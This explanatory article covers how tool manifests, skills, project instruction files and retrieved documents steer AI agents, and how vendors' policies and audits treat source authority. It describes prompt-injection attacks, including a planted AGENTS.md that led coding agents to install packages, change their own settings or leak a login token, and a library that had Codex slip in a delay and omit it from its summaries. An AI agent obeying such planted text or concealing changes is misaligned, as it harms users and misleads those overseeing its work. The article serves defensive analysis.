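# Source trust for AI agents: how skills, tools and retrieved documents steer what an agent does

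## What does an agent read before it acts?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. A surrounding program, called the host, gives the model text, and the model writes either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a search function or a payment system. When the model requests a tool, the host runs it, adds the result to the text and gives all of the text back to the model. The loop ends when the model writes an answer without requesting another tool, or when the host stops it.

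An agent's context is the text available to its model at a given turn, and the person who set the task usually wrote only a small part of it. The rest includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of tools from outside firms, installable instruction files known as skills, and passages from documents, e-mails and web pages. Any of these can change what the agent does next, and some come from strangers. Source trust is the problem of deciding which sources should steer the agent and finding out which ones do.

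A language model has no memory between turns, so the host supplies the accumulated text each time. Anthropic's billing rules for its Claude models show how much that text includes. Anthropic charges for the tokens, or word fragments, in the tools' names, descriptions and schemas, in the model's requests to use the tools, and in the results. Labels mark which parts of the text came from the developer, the user or a tool. But the labels are tokens too, and they work only to the extent that training has made the model respect them.

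A hypothetical furniture maker uses an agent to pay supplier invoices. The company wrote the system prompt and a payment tool, and installed an invoice skill from a public registry. It connected the agent to a mail tool server, an outside firm's program for searching, reading and sending e-mail. It also gave the agent a searchable folder of supplier contracts, price lists and letters. A clerk asks the agent to pay the new invoice from Northfield Timber. Before it makes any payment, the agent will have read text from the company, the clerk, the skill's author, the mail firm, and the supplier or someone posing as the supplier.

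### Tool manifests and the Model Context Protocol

A model uses a tool by writing a structured request that names the tool and fills in the arguments, since it cannot run the tool itself. To write the request, it needs a description of the tool, called the tool manifest. The manifest contains a name, a few sentences on what the tool does, and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the parameters and their types. Anthropic's *Define tools* gives the example of get_weather, which has a one-line description, a required text field for the location and an optional unit field that accepts only Celsius or Fahrenheit. In the invoice case, the manifest for sending mail would list a recipient, a subject and a body.

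Most manifests from outside firms now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, as the Agentic AI Foundation recounts. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, date it to November of that year. They explain that connecting M applications to N tools used to require up to M × N separate integrations, whereas MCP lets any compliant application call any compliant tool. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software development kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

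Under the Model Context Protocol specification (2025), a client, the part of the host that implements the protocol, requests the server's list of tools, and the server returns the manifests. The model selects a tool, and the client sends the call to the server and passes the result back to the model. A server can also notify the client that its list has changed, and the client then fetches the new one. The mail firm can therefore rewrite its tool descriptions after the furniture maker's engineers have read and approved them.

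The host controls how the manifests get from the client into the context and, as AI Engineer explains, can adapt them to the format its model expects. On Anthropic's API, the developer passes the tool definitions as a separate parameter, and the API combines these with the tool configuration and the developer's own system prompt into a single system prompt. In the template that Anthropic publishes, the definitions come before the developer's text. If the furniture maker's agent runs on Claude in this way, the mail firm's sentences are in the same system prompt as the furniture maker's standing instructions, and come before them. They are there from the first turn, even if the agent never sends a message.

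Under the design principles of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the full history stays with the host. This protects the conversation from the servers, but it does not separate one server's text from another's once the host has given both to the same model. Tool names can also clash, because the protocol's current draft does not require them to be unique across servers. Two servers may each offer a tool called "search", for example. The draft advises hosts to add a prefix, but warns against using the name a server gives itself for this, since another server may use the same one.

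The same draft lists optional annotations that describe a tool's behaviour. Clients must treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The draft leaves the client to determine which servers are trusted.

### Skills and their staged loading

A tool lets an agent perform an operation, such as sending mail, while a skill gives it a procedure to follow. A skill might cover how to check a particular kind of invoice, the order of the steps, and what to do when the numbers don't match. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) explains that the format was created because agents had general abilities but lacked the expertise that real work demands.

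A skill is a folder. *Agent Skills*, Anthropic's reference documentation, uses a PDF-processing skill as its example. That skill's folder holds a file named SKILL.md, a form-filling guide, a longer reference file and a directory with a script that fills in forms. Every skill must have a SKILL.md file; the other files are optional. SKILL.md starts with a short header, which contains a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024, followed by instructions in ordinary prose.

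The agent does not take in all of this at once. Developers call the scheme progressive disclosure, and it has three stages.

1. At startup the host places the name and description of every installed skill in the context, at a cost of about 100 tokens each. Anthropic puts them in the system prompt. The implementers' guide of Agent Skills, the open standard, also allows the description of a special skill-loading tool as the place.
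2. When a task matches a description, the model calls for SKILL.md, and the full instructions enter the context. Anthropic's guideline for this stage is under 5,000 tokens.
3. If the instructions refer to other files, the model opens those it needs. If they call for a script, the model has the script run, and only its output comes back.

In Anthropic's worked example, a user asks for the text of a PDF and a summary. The model reads SKILL.md, finds that the task involves no form, and never opens the form-filling guide. The scheme is designed to save space in this way. *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account of an in-house system, describes much the same arrangement outside Anthropic's products, where the system prompt contains the skill descriptions and a tool loads the whole file.

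In the second stage, most hosts let the model judge which skills match the task instead of using a keyword rule, so the wording of a skill's description influences whether the model reads the rest of the skill. A user can also call up a skill directly, usually by typing its name after a slash.

A script's code, by contrast, does not enter the context, so the model may act on a line such as "Validation passed" without having read the program that printed it. Suppose the furniture maker's invoice skill includes a script that checks account numbers. The agent runs it because SKILL.md calls for it, and the context then contains the result but not how the script reached it or what else the script did.

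Skill text also tends to stay in the context. When a session grows too long, hosts shorten or summarise older messages, and the guide advises them to exempt skill instructions because an agent that loses them gets worse at its task without any visible error. The reasoning is sound, but it means a long session can keep the skill's instructions word for word and only a summary of the clerk's original request.

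Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced the format on October 16, 2025, and the company published it as an open standard on December 18. On October 22, 2026, Anthropic gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body it had founded with Block and OpenAI the year before. It had already given the foundation MCP. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) counts more than 70 agent platforms that support the format, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. It also reports 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. Angie Jones, in the foundation's announcement, *Agent Skills*, attributes both totals to a single registry, skills.sh, so they cover only that registry and exclude skills that companies share internally. Anthropic proposed that the foundation begin with versioned releases,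 a formal process for changes, and security guidance for people who write and install skills.

### Documents found by similarity search

The supplier folder may hold thousands of pages, far more than the agent should read for one invoice. A common solution is similarity search. A program first cuts every document into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A second model, the embedding model, converts each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers, in such a way that passages on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. When the agent searches, the program converts the query in the same way and scores each passage, most often by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

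cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the query's vector, d is the passage's vector, and a score of 1 means the two point in the same direction. The program returns the k passages with the highest scores, and the host adds their text to the context.

In a toy example with two numbers per vector, the query "Northfield Timber bank details" has the vector (0.6, 0.8). A recent letter headed "Our bank details have changed" has (0.8, 0.6), the payment clause of the signed contract has (0.96, 0.28), and a price list has (1, 0). All four vectors have length 1, so each document's score is its dot product with the query: 0.96 for the letter, 0.80 for the contract and 0.60 for the price list. With k = 2, the letter enters the context first, followed by the contract clause.

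The score measures how closely a letter matches the subject, regardless of who wrote it or whether it is genuine, so a forged letter about bank details can score as high as a real one. Cutting documents into passages makes the source even harder to judge, because a passage can arrive without its letterhead, date or signature unless the program attaches them. Operators can add filters by date, folder or author, and many agents search by keyword or open files directly. These methods change which text comes back, but it still goes into the same context.

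### The invoice agent's context at the moment of payment

By the time the agent is ready to request the payment, its context might look like this.

| Text | Who wrote it | How it entered |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The company | System prompt, at startup |
| Manifests of the mail tools | The mail firm | System prompt, at startup |
| Name and description of the invoice skill | The skill's author | System prompt, at startup |
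| Request to pay Northfield Timber | The clerk | User message |
| Full SKILL.md of the invoice skill | The skill's author | Tool result, after the model selected the skill |
| E-mail with the invoice | Whoever sent it | Tool result, from the mail server |
| Passages on bank details | Suppliers, or whoever filed the documents | Tool result, from the folder search |
| Verdict on the account number | The skill's script | Tool result, from running the script |

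The company's manifest for its own payment tool would also be in the system prompt. Half of the rows are tool results. The company installed the skill so that the agent would follow its instructions, but those instructions arrive by the same route as an e-mail that anyone with the address could have sent. The implementers' guide suggests wrapping skill text in identifying tags, partly so that the model can tell it from other content. The tags help the model recognize skill text, but they are themselves only more text in the sequence.

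### Authority, reliability and provenance

Authority is a source's permission to determine what the agent does. The clerk has some authority, since she may order a payment, but the supplier has none, even if it requests prompt payment on the invoice. Model developers and operators set the rules for which sources should have authority and how much.

Reliability is how likely a source's factual claims are to be true, and it varies independently of authority. Northfield Timber probably knows better than the clerk what it delivered and at what price, so the agent should take the amount from the invoice. But the clerk still decides whether to pay, even if they misremember the amount. An agent that treats reliable sources as authoritative will do whatever its best-informed supplier asks.

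Provenance is the record of where a piece of content came from and how it reached the agent. For the letter about bank details, it would include the file, the person who saved it, the date, and the search that brought it into this run. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an inventory, which shows which skills were available, from provenance, which shows which of them took part in a particular run. The paper also cautions that a log entry showing that the agent opened SKILL.md proves only that the file was loaded, not that the agent carried out its instructions.

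Prompt injection is text from a source without authority that a model follows as an instruction, such as a sentence in the invoice e-mail that led the agent to change the payee. Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool manifest, so the text is in the context from the first turn, before the agent has opened any messages. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) wrote in March that language models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions from those an attacker has embedded in a web page, e-mail or calendar event. They also observed that users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, so the risk depends on which servers are combined. The mail server and the supplier folder might each pass a review and still be dangerous together, since one brings in strangers' text and the other holds confidential contracts.

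### Why a skill is neither a software package nor a document

Anthropic's documentation advises users to treat installing a skill like installing software. The comparison is exact for a skill's scripts, and what they can reach depends greatly on where they run. On Anthropic's API, a skill runs in a sealed container without network access. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, it has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer.

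The comparison with ordinary packages fits SKILL.md less well. A reviewer can in principle trace what a package does by reading its code, but a skill's payload can be prose. The effect of that prose depends on the model that interprets it and on whatever else is in the context, so the same sentence might change what one model does and not affect another. A sentence in the invoice skill that named the wrong account for refunds could misdirect them, even if the folder contained no code for a malware scanner to examine.

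Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the format. An MCP tool takes typed arguments, which keep data partly separate from instructions, but a skill has no such separation because its core is free-form instruction. They consider this a property of the specification that every compliant product inherits, unlike sandboxing, which each product can decide for itself. They analyzed the published design and known incidents to identify where agents are vulnerable, but did not measure how often attacks on models succeed.

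An agent reads a document such as a contract for the facts in it, so a developer can sensibly tell the agent to ignore any instructions it finds there, even if the model does not always obey. A skill is useful only if the agent follows its instructions, so the decision about whether to trust it comes earlier, when the skill is installed. Li and colleagues object that this single approval then persists, without the confirmation of each action that an MCP client may require.

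Whether a file is a skill or a retrieved document depends on how the host uses it, not on what it contains. Xia and colleagues count any instruction file as a skill if the host supplies it as a reusable unit, even if the host loads it in every run, and they note that retrieved context can also deliver skills. Some skills are never deliberately installed. Many hosts scan the project folder in which the agent is working, and by convention, a skill found there usually overrides one of the same name that the user installed personally. A developer who downloads someone else's project and starts an agent in it may therefore give the agent new instructions without choosing them. The implementers' guide recommends that hosts consider loading such skills only after the user has marked the folder as trusted.

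## Which sources are meant to have authority over an agent?

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are published documents that set out whom each company's models should obey. They describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models don't always behave that way. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Spec a "north star" and present tests of how well models follow it.

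### OpenAI's chain of command

A model can receive conflicting instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes how the company handles these conflicts with a "chain of command", which gives every instruction an authority level.

The October 27, 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes five levels of authority. Root rules come from OpenAI, and nobody can override them. System rules also come from OpenAI, which can change them through system messages, but developers and users cannot. Developer instructions come next, then user instructions. Guidelines come last. They are defaults, such as tone, that the model may drop when the context suggests that the user would want something else. Tool results, file attachments and quoted text are outside the five levels and have no authority by default, so the model should treat any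 instructions in them as information.

When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher level, or the later one if both are at the same level. Suppose the furniture maker's system prompt allows payments only to accounts on file, and the clerk asks the agent to use the account number in a new letter. The company's rule is at the developer level and the clerk's request is at the user level, so the agent should refuse to pay the new account. If the clerk first asks for full payment and then for half, the agent should pay half. The agent should not treat a sentence in the letter asking for payment by Friday as a competing instruction, because the letter has no level of authority.

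The authority of any source has limits. OpenAI says its model should refuse some categories of request, such as help with a violent act, no matter who asks.

Text without authority can also gain it. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the 2024 edition, quotes the rule on untrusted data and its exception, that explicit instructions in unquoted text can override the default. If the clerk writes "follow the steps in the attached checklist", she gives the checklist some of her own authority.

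### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, uses the word "principals" for the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, operators (the companies and individuals who build on Claude) and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but the order is not strict. For example, operators cannot remove certain user protections, and an operator who asks for something clearly harmful loses some of the trust operators normally get.

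Anthropic classes every other source as a non-principal, including other people, other AI agents, documents, search results and tool outputs. Claude should treat instructions from these sources as information. In the constitution's example, a user shares an email that contains instructions. Claude should not follow them directly, but it should take into account that the email contains them when it works out what its principals want.

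Anthropic's rule is close to OpenAI's, and the two give the same result for an ordinary supplier letter. They differ more in method, because OpenAI ranks instructions and gives a procedure for conflicts, while Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement of what a principal would want.

Tool manifests fit neither scheme neatly. The mail firm's tool descriptions may appear in the system prompt alongside the furniture maker's instructions, and *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) observes that models treat tool descriptions as trusted context. But the mail firm is not the operator. Under the constitution, operators accept Anthropic's usage policies and take responsibility for how Claude is used on their platforms, as the furniture maker did. A sensible reading is that the agent can use the manifest to learn how to call the mail tools, but the manifest has no authority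 over anything else. A model that judges authority by position in the context would give the manifest much more authority.

### The 2024 instruction hierarchy

Both documents build on an idea from *The Instruction Hierarchy*, an April 2024 paper by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI. They argued that models were vulnerable to prompt injection because they often gave a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from users and third parties. In one of their examples, an e-mail assistant opens a message containing an order to forward the whole inbox to the sender.

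"The Instruction Hierarchy: Training LLMs to Prioritize Privileged Instructions" (2024) proposes an order of privilege, with system messages at the top, then user messages, then the outputs of models and tools. Under this order, a model should follow a lower-level instruction that agrees with the higher ones and ignore one that conflicts with them. To teach a model to follow compatible instructions, the researchers split a request into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the request whole. To teach it to ignore conflicting ones, they inserted a conflicting instruction at a lower level and trained the model to answer as if it had never seen it. They treated every instruction in web pages and other tool results as conflicting. The trained version of GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted attacks better, including some types absent from its training,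 but it also refused some harmless requests.

OpenAI announced in July 2024 that GPT-4o mini was the first model in its API to use the method. It had already published the first Model Spec (OpenAI, 2024), which gives every message one of five roles: platform, developer, user, assistant or tool. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* summarizes that edition's order of authority as platform, developer, user, tool. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* gives the order in the 2025 revision as platform, developer, user, guideline, untrusted text. OpenAI later divided the platform level into root and system.

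The change at the bottom of the list matters for agents because it clarifies that a tool has no authority, rather than just the lowest rank. An agent would still obey a lowest-ranked tool whenever no higher source had said otherwise, and no system prompt can forbid everything in advance. For example, the furniture maker's prompt may contain no rule against sending price lists to a competitor. If a tool's output included an instruction to send them, the agent would have to follow it if the tool had the lowest rank, but not if the tool had no authority. The first edition already had the rule on untrusted data, so the revision probably just made the wording clearer, and the commentary on it takes the same view.

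### Permission to instruct and truth of claims

The word "trust" can refer to a source's authority or to its reliability. The chain of command covers only authority. Anthropic's constitution also addresses reliability. Claude may reasonably rely on the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be sceptical of content from low-quality websites. It should still treat instructions found in either source as information rather than commands.

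For the invoice agent, the two judgements come apart in nearly every row.

| Source | May it instruct the agent? | What is it good evidence of? |
|---|---|---|
| The company's system prompt | Yes, within the model developer's limits | The company's payment rules |
| The clerk | Yes, within the company's rules | Which invoice to pay |
| Northfield's invoice | No | What Northfield delivered and what it charges |
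| The signed contract | No | The agreed prices, and the account at the time of signing |
| A letter announcing new bank details | No | Very little until someone confirms it |
| The mail tool's manifest | No | How to call the mail tool |
| The invoice skill | Disputed | How its author thinks invoices should be checked |

If Northfield's invoice for £4,200 also includes a request to pay a different company, the agent should use the figure but report the request to the clerk. Northfield has no authority to change the payee, even if its information about its timber is accurate.

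The letter about bank details is harder to handle because it need not contain an instruction. It can simply state that Northfield's account number has changed. The clerk has asked the agent to pay Northfield, so if the agent believes the letter, it sends the money to the wrong account while obeying only the clerk. Besides a chain of command, the company therefore needs a rule about evidence, such as calling the supplier on a phone number it already has before accepting a new account number.

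Coding agents recently ran into the same difficulty with documentation that wasn't meant to deceive them. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt to help AI agents read them. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers examined 8,265 such files on 6,214 domains belonging to large companies and defence contractors, and found 120 that pointed to unregistered software packages or domain names. The researchers registered some of the names and put up packages that reported back when installed. In less than an hour they received a signal from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, quotes Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, who says that agents "treat vendor docs as ground truth" and that the people supervising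 them do too. The documentation came from genuine companies, but it was wrong, and anyone could have registered the missing names.

### Does installing a skill delegate authority?

A skill's instructions come from a third party, and many hosts deliver them as a tool result, which has no authority under OpenAI's default. But the furniture maker installed the invoice skill so that its agent would follow it. Somebody must have delegated some authority to the skill, but it is hard to say how much.

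The argument for full delegation is that installing a skill makes its instructions the installer's own, whoever wrote them. An agent can't ignore a company's system prompt just because a consultant wrote it. Similarly, when a firm adopts an outside accountant's purchasing manual, the whole manual becomes firm policy, including the pages no manager has read. OpenAI's exception for explicit instructions could allow this kind of delegation, since a host that lists a skill in the system prompt and tells the model to use it has arguably given an explicit instruction.

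There is also a practical argument for having an agent follow an installed skill even when a step looks odd. People install skills for knowledge they lack, so they may not see the point of the most valuable steps. For instance, an experienced bookkeeper might write a skill that holds every invoice arriving within a week of a change of address. If the agent follows only the steps whose purpose is obvious to the clerk who installed the skill, it will skip that one. On this view, whoever installs a skill accepts responsibility for its contents, and the agent should not reconsider that decision at every step.

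Even when the clerk delegates fully, she cannot give a skill more authority than she has, so a skill she installs cannot cancel the company's rule about accounts on file. Anthropic's constitution has a similar principle that the authority to approve cannot grow as an approval passes from one AI agent to another.

The case for limited delegation starts from what the installer agreed to. A clerk who installs an invoice checker has agreed to have invoices checked, but not to have the supplier contracts uploaded, even if that step was in the folder when she clicked "install". She doesn't have to rule out such steps in advance, just as an employer who hires a bookkeeper doesn't have to say that the bookkeeper may not sell the building. Often the installer has seen only a name and a short description. ramimac's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* also points out that a skill can fetch content from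 an outside address, and that this content can change after installation. The installer can hardly have consented to content that didn't exist yet.

Anthropic warns, in documentation quoted by ramimac, that a malicious skill can direct Claude to use tools or run code in ways that do not match the skill's "stated purpose". Such a mismatch would not indicate a problem if installing a skill authorized it to direct the agent to do anything.

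The weakness of this position is that the skill's author writes the statement of purpose. An attacker can claim wide authority by describing a skill as help with "all finance tasks". ramimac calls a skill's metadata "just a label" and notes that anyone can claim a skill is "verified" or "official", and that enforcement is left to each marketplace. A stated purpose also doesn't specify how the skill may achieve it. A skill that sends a copy of every invoice to an outside service to look for duplicates is arguably checking invoices. To be useful, the limit has to depend on the installer's expectations and the current task as well as the description. One way to apply it is to ask whether the company, if it saw the step, would recognize it as part of what it installed the skill to do.

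With that correction, limited delegation seems the better rule. The two positions agree on the ordinary steps of an honest skill, which are most of what an agent will read. They disagree when a step would surprise the person who installed the skill. In that case, asking the clerk does little harm compared with an upload that nobody can reverse. But the rule depends on the model recognizing a surprising step, and an attacker will try to make the step look routine. The rule also doesn't catch false information that fits the skill's purpose, such as a wrong account number for refunds in the invoice skill.

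Anthropic strongly recommends that people use skills only from trusted sources, meaning skills they wrote themselves or obtained from Anthropic, and that they audit any others thoroughly before use. The advice is prudent, but taken literally it would rule out almost all of the million skills that Anthropic counts as published. It also leaves open how far an agent should follow a skill once someone has judged its source trustworthy.

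Research on README files, the setup guides that accompany software projects, suggests a more graded approach. A user who asks an agent to set up a project presumably wants it to follow the README, so these files have some authority by implication too. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports that the researchers recommend that agents treat outside documentation as "partially-trusted input" and check each requested action in proportion to its sensitivity. An agent using the invoice skill could then compare totals without asking anyone, but would need confirmation before sending a file outside the company.

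### Project files that gain authority from their location

Someone has usually installed a skill, but coding agents also follow instruction files that nobody installed. AGENTS.md is a plain text file that developers place in a project folder to tell agents how to build the software, which tests to run and what style to use. Claude Code has an equivalent called CLAUDE.md. The host looks for a file with the right name in the folder where the user starts the agent and adds its text to the context. Under the public AGENTS.md convention, the file closest to the code being edited takes precedence, and the user's explicit requests override all the files.

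The arrangement treats a file's location as evidence of who wrote it. In a company's own project, the people who can write to the folder are mostly colleagues, so a file found there probably reflects what the team wants. The location is no longer good evidence when someone else can write to the folder, as with a project copied from a stranger. Prompt Security, a firm that sells security products, objects in *When your repo starts talking* that the format has no security model and no boundary between documentation and privileged instructions. The firm says that an agent sees policy where a developer sees documentation.

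A software library can also add the file to a project later. NVIDIA demonstrated a malicious library that checks whether Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is running and, if so, writes its own AGENTS.md into the project. The file contained instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to programs it worked on and to leave the change out of its summaries. The developer in this scenario chose the library as code, but it also became a source of instructions for the agent. A library that runs on a developer's machine can already do a lot of damage, but here the agent would write the harmful change into the developer's own code.

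### The hostile AGENTS.md in a Downloads folder

On October 22, 2026, the security firm Forever Security reported finding an AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder with instructions for a coding agent to install a malicious package, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). The file was aimed at Codex and looked like a long, dull set of engineering guidelines. The firm's monitoring software stopped the installation, but nobody knew how the file had got into the folder.

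The researchers Gal Weizman and Omer Samet showed that a web page can save a file named AGENTS.md to a user's Downloads folder without asking. VPNLab.io's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports that Chrome, Edge and Firefox allowed this with only a notification, while Brave asked for approval. Operating systems make users approve a downloaded program before it runs, but a text file doesn't trigger that check.

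According to Help Net Security, Codex follows instructions in such files only in trusted folders, and the Downloads folder becomes trusted after the user has worked there. In Forever Security's tests, Codex followed the file's instructions in more than 90% of attempts, whatever task the user had given it. It first changed its own settings, which apply to every later session on the computer. Most of the tests replaced the real package with a harmless program that opens a calculator.

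Claude Code was harder to fool, and the researchers had to write a different file for it. That file asked the agent to send its traffic through a supposed company gateway, which exposed the user's login token. The attack worked about half the time, but this figure is only a rough guide because Help Net Security reports it as the rate at which Claude made the settings change, and VPNLab.io as the rate at which the attack led to code execution. Neither gives the number of runs. Forever Security also found that about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads at least sometimes, which may not be true of other people.

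Weizman and Samet concluded that there was "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch". They argued that an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as designed, much like a browser that displays a phishing page. VPNLab.io reports that neither company commented on the research and that both advise users to start agents in the project's own directory. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports the same advice, along with advice to keep approval prompts and the sandbox switched on.

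The researchers are right that no component malfunctioned. The comparison with a browser is weaker, since a browser shows the phishing page and the user types the password, whereas Codex read the file and carried out the order itself. The developers could also make different design choices. The user marked the folder as trusted once, and that trust then covered a file that arrived later from somewhere else. A host could ask again when a new instruction file appears, and it could refuse to let a project file change settings for the whole computer, which no project's style guide needs to do.

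The models already make some judgements of this kind. Help Net Security notes that an agent refuses a short, bare request to install the package, so the planted file's length and mundane tone helped it succeed. Agents accepted the same order when it looked like ordinary project policy, although its author had no more right to give it.

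## How do models weigh one source against another in practice?

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to treat a supplier's letter as information and a clerk's request as an instruction. To see how models actually treat such text, researchers usually keep a claim's wording the same and change only the source attached to it, so that any difference in the model's answer comes from the source. Most of these experiments test how reliable a model considers a source. Tests of authority more often use hostile instructions, but an audit from July 2026 used ordinary conflicting facts.

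### The provenance-sensitivity audit

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, use the example of an e-mail agent that must send a contract to Alice. Its context holds a trusted directory entry, an out-of-date memory, and an untrusted note that names other recipients. The agent may pick the right address and still be sensitive to the outdated one in memory, which would show only if the directory entry were missing. A test that checks only the final action cannot distinguish this agent from one that relies on the directory alone.

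The researchers built 450 tasks in which a model has to choose its next action. They wrote 250 themselves and adapted 200 from two existing benchmarks for tool-using agents. Each task has one correct tool and correct values for two arguments, so there are 1,350 decisions in all. Each task also has eight removable pieces of text, such as the current request, a trusted record or an old preference.

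They labelled every piece of text separately for the choice of tool and for each argument, because a source may have permission to decide one but not another. An old address doesn't affect whether to use the mail tool, but it competes with the correct address as the recipient. Text is valid for a decision if its source has permission to make that decision and the text supports the correct value. It is invalid if its source lacks that permission and the text supports a different value. Almost everything else is neutral, including an untrusted note that agrees with the correct value. In the furniture maker's case, Northfield's invoice could be valid for the amount and invalid for the account number. These labels involve some judgement. When three outside annotators relabelled a sample, their consensus matched the original label 78.9% of the time.

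The audit measures a model's support for the correct value by the probabilities it gives to the tokens in that value. If the value has m tokens, and q_t is the probability of token t given the prompt and the tokens before it, the target score is:

v = Σ [log q_t − log(1 − q_t)], summed over t = 1 to m

Each term is the logarithm of the odds that the model writes the right token. A token with a probability of one half adds nothing to the score, a more likely one raises it, and a less likely one lowers it.

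In the main test, Liao and colleagues started from a context without any invalid text and added one sentence that either supported the correct value or named a rival. In one task, the correct action was to exchange items and the rival was to cancel the order. A short marker before the sentence labelled its source as either trusted and current or untrusted and external. The prompt also included a policy on which sources may determine the action. The two versions of each sentence differed only in the marker. The table shows the average change in the target score across four models.

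| Added sentence | Marked trusted | Marked untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the correct value | +0.448 | −0.052 |
| Names a rival value | −2.079 | −1.098 |

The models did respond to the marker. But under the policy, the untrusted source should not have affected the decision at all, so a model that followed it exactly should have shown a drop near zero. The untrusted claim instead kept about half its effect (1.098 / 2.079 ≈ 0.53). If the right value is a single token with an initial probability of 90%, a drop of 2.079 lowers that to about 53%, and a drop of 1.098 lowers it to about 75%. The right value remains the more likely one in both cases, so a large change in the score need not change the action.

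Actions changed much less often. Across five models, changing the marker altered the chosen tool or argument in 5.4% of cases with a rival claim and 1.7% of cases with a supporting claim. The models differed a lot. The figures were 8.3% and 1.0% for Llama-3.3-70B, but 0.8% and 0.6% for the small Qwen3-4B.

Most of the changes were improvements. When the marker on a rival claim changed from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of decisions went from wrong to right and 1.2% went from right to wrong. "Wrong" here means different from the reference answer, which is a little strict. The policy allows a rival claim from a trusted source to affect the decision, so a model that follows one has arguably not broken the policy.

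Liao and colleagues then tested what happens when valid text is missing. For each valid piece of text, they compared the model's answers with the full context, with that piece removed, and with both that piece and all the invalid text removed. In 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons, the model was right with the full context, wrong without the valid piece, and right again when the invalid text was also removed. In one baggage task, the user had authorized two bags, but an old preference was for four. Qwen3-4B answered two with the full context, four without the current authorization, and two when the old preference was also removed.

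This pattern links the error to the unauthorized text that stayed in the context, but the researchers removed all of that text at once, so the result doesn't identify which piece was responsible. They also scored every subset of the eight pieces to look for combinations with an outsized effect. Combinations with invalid text accounted for more than their share of these effects when evidence was incomplete, but the excess disappeared near the full context. The excess also reversed when they compared the invalid text with other text that played the same competing role, so the analysis provides little evidence about the effect of authority itself.

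The 5.4% and 2.4% rates come from a stress test in which every task contains conflicting text by design, so they don't estimate how often deployed agents go wrong. The target score requires token probabilities, so the main results cover only open-weight models. The largest had 70 billion parameters, well short of the best commercial systems. The marker was a line of text, whereas a real agent receives claims through channels such as tool results or user messages.

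### Tool results compared with plain text

*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) reports three small studies of that question in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Bronder was concerned that an agent might save an unchecked guess to its memory store and that a new session might retrieve it days later as a tool result. With a record number and a timestamp attached, the guess would look like something the agent had looked up.

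The model had to choose one of three colour codes for a named item or abstain. Bronder planted a code in one of the messages and counted how often the model gave that code when it was false.

| Study | No claim | Earlier assistant message | Tool result | Tool result marked "unchecked" | Announced text in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 9 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 22 | 14 of 24 | 15 of 24 | not tested |
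| August 13 | not tested | 0 of 24 | 7 of 24 | not tested | not tested |
| August 14 | not tested | not tested | 57 of 60 | not tested | 60 of 60 |

In the first two studies, the model seemed to give tool results special weight. It often adopted a false code from a tool result but never from an earlier assistant message. Bronder had registered his prediction before the second study, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0047). However, the rate at which the model adopted false codes from tool results had halved in four days, with no change in the set-up.

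The third study made the comparison fairer to plain text. The user's first message told the model to inspect two records, one from a tool and one in ordinary text, and Bronder varied which of them named the item. He predicted that the model would adopt the false code more often from the tool result, but it did so slightly more often from the text, where it adopted the code every time. One explanation is that the earlier studies told the model to retrieve a record and only the tool result fit that description, whereas this study presented the text as a record too. Both rates were at or near the maximum, so the study can't show that the two channels have equal influence.

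Nothing in the conversations showed that the planted code was false, so the model may simply have been doing the task as set. In a separate run, when the model had a tool for checking the code, it used the tool in all 144 conversations and never gave a false answer. Using the tool carried no penalty and its results were always correct, which is seldom true of checks in real work.

A much larger set of experiments did find an advantage for tools. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave nine open-weight models arithmetic problems together with a proposed answer. For example, a calculator might report 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the answer is 127. All nine models adopted the same wrong value more often when it came from a tool than from a user.

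The user's wording mattered much more than the name of the tool, which made little difference. Models accepted a wrong number more readily after "my calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is", by a median of 17.6 percentage points. The advantage therefore depends on what the text claims about its origin, and anyone who controls the text can make that claim.

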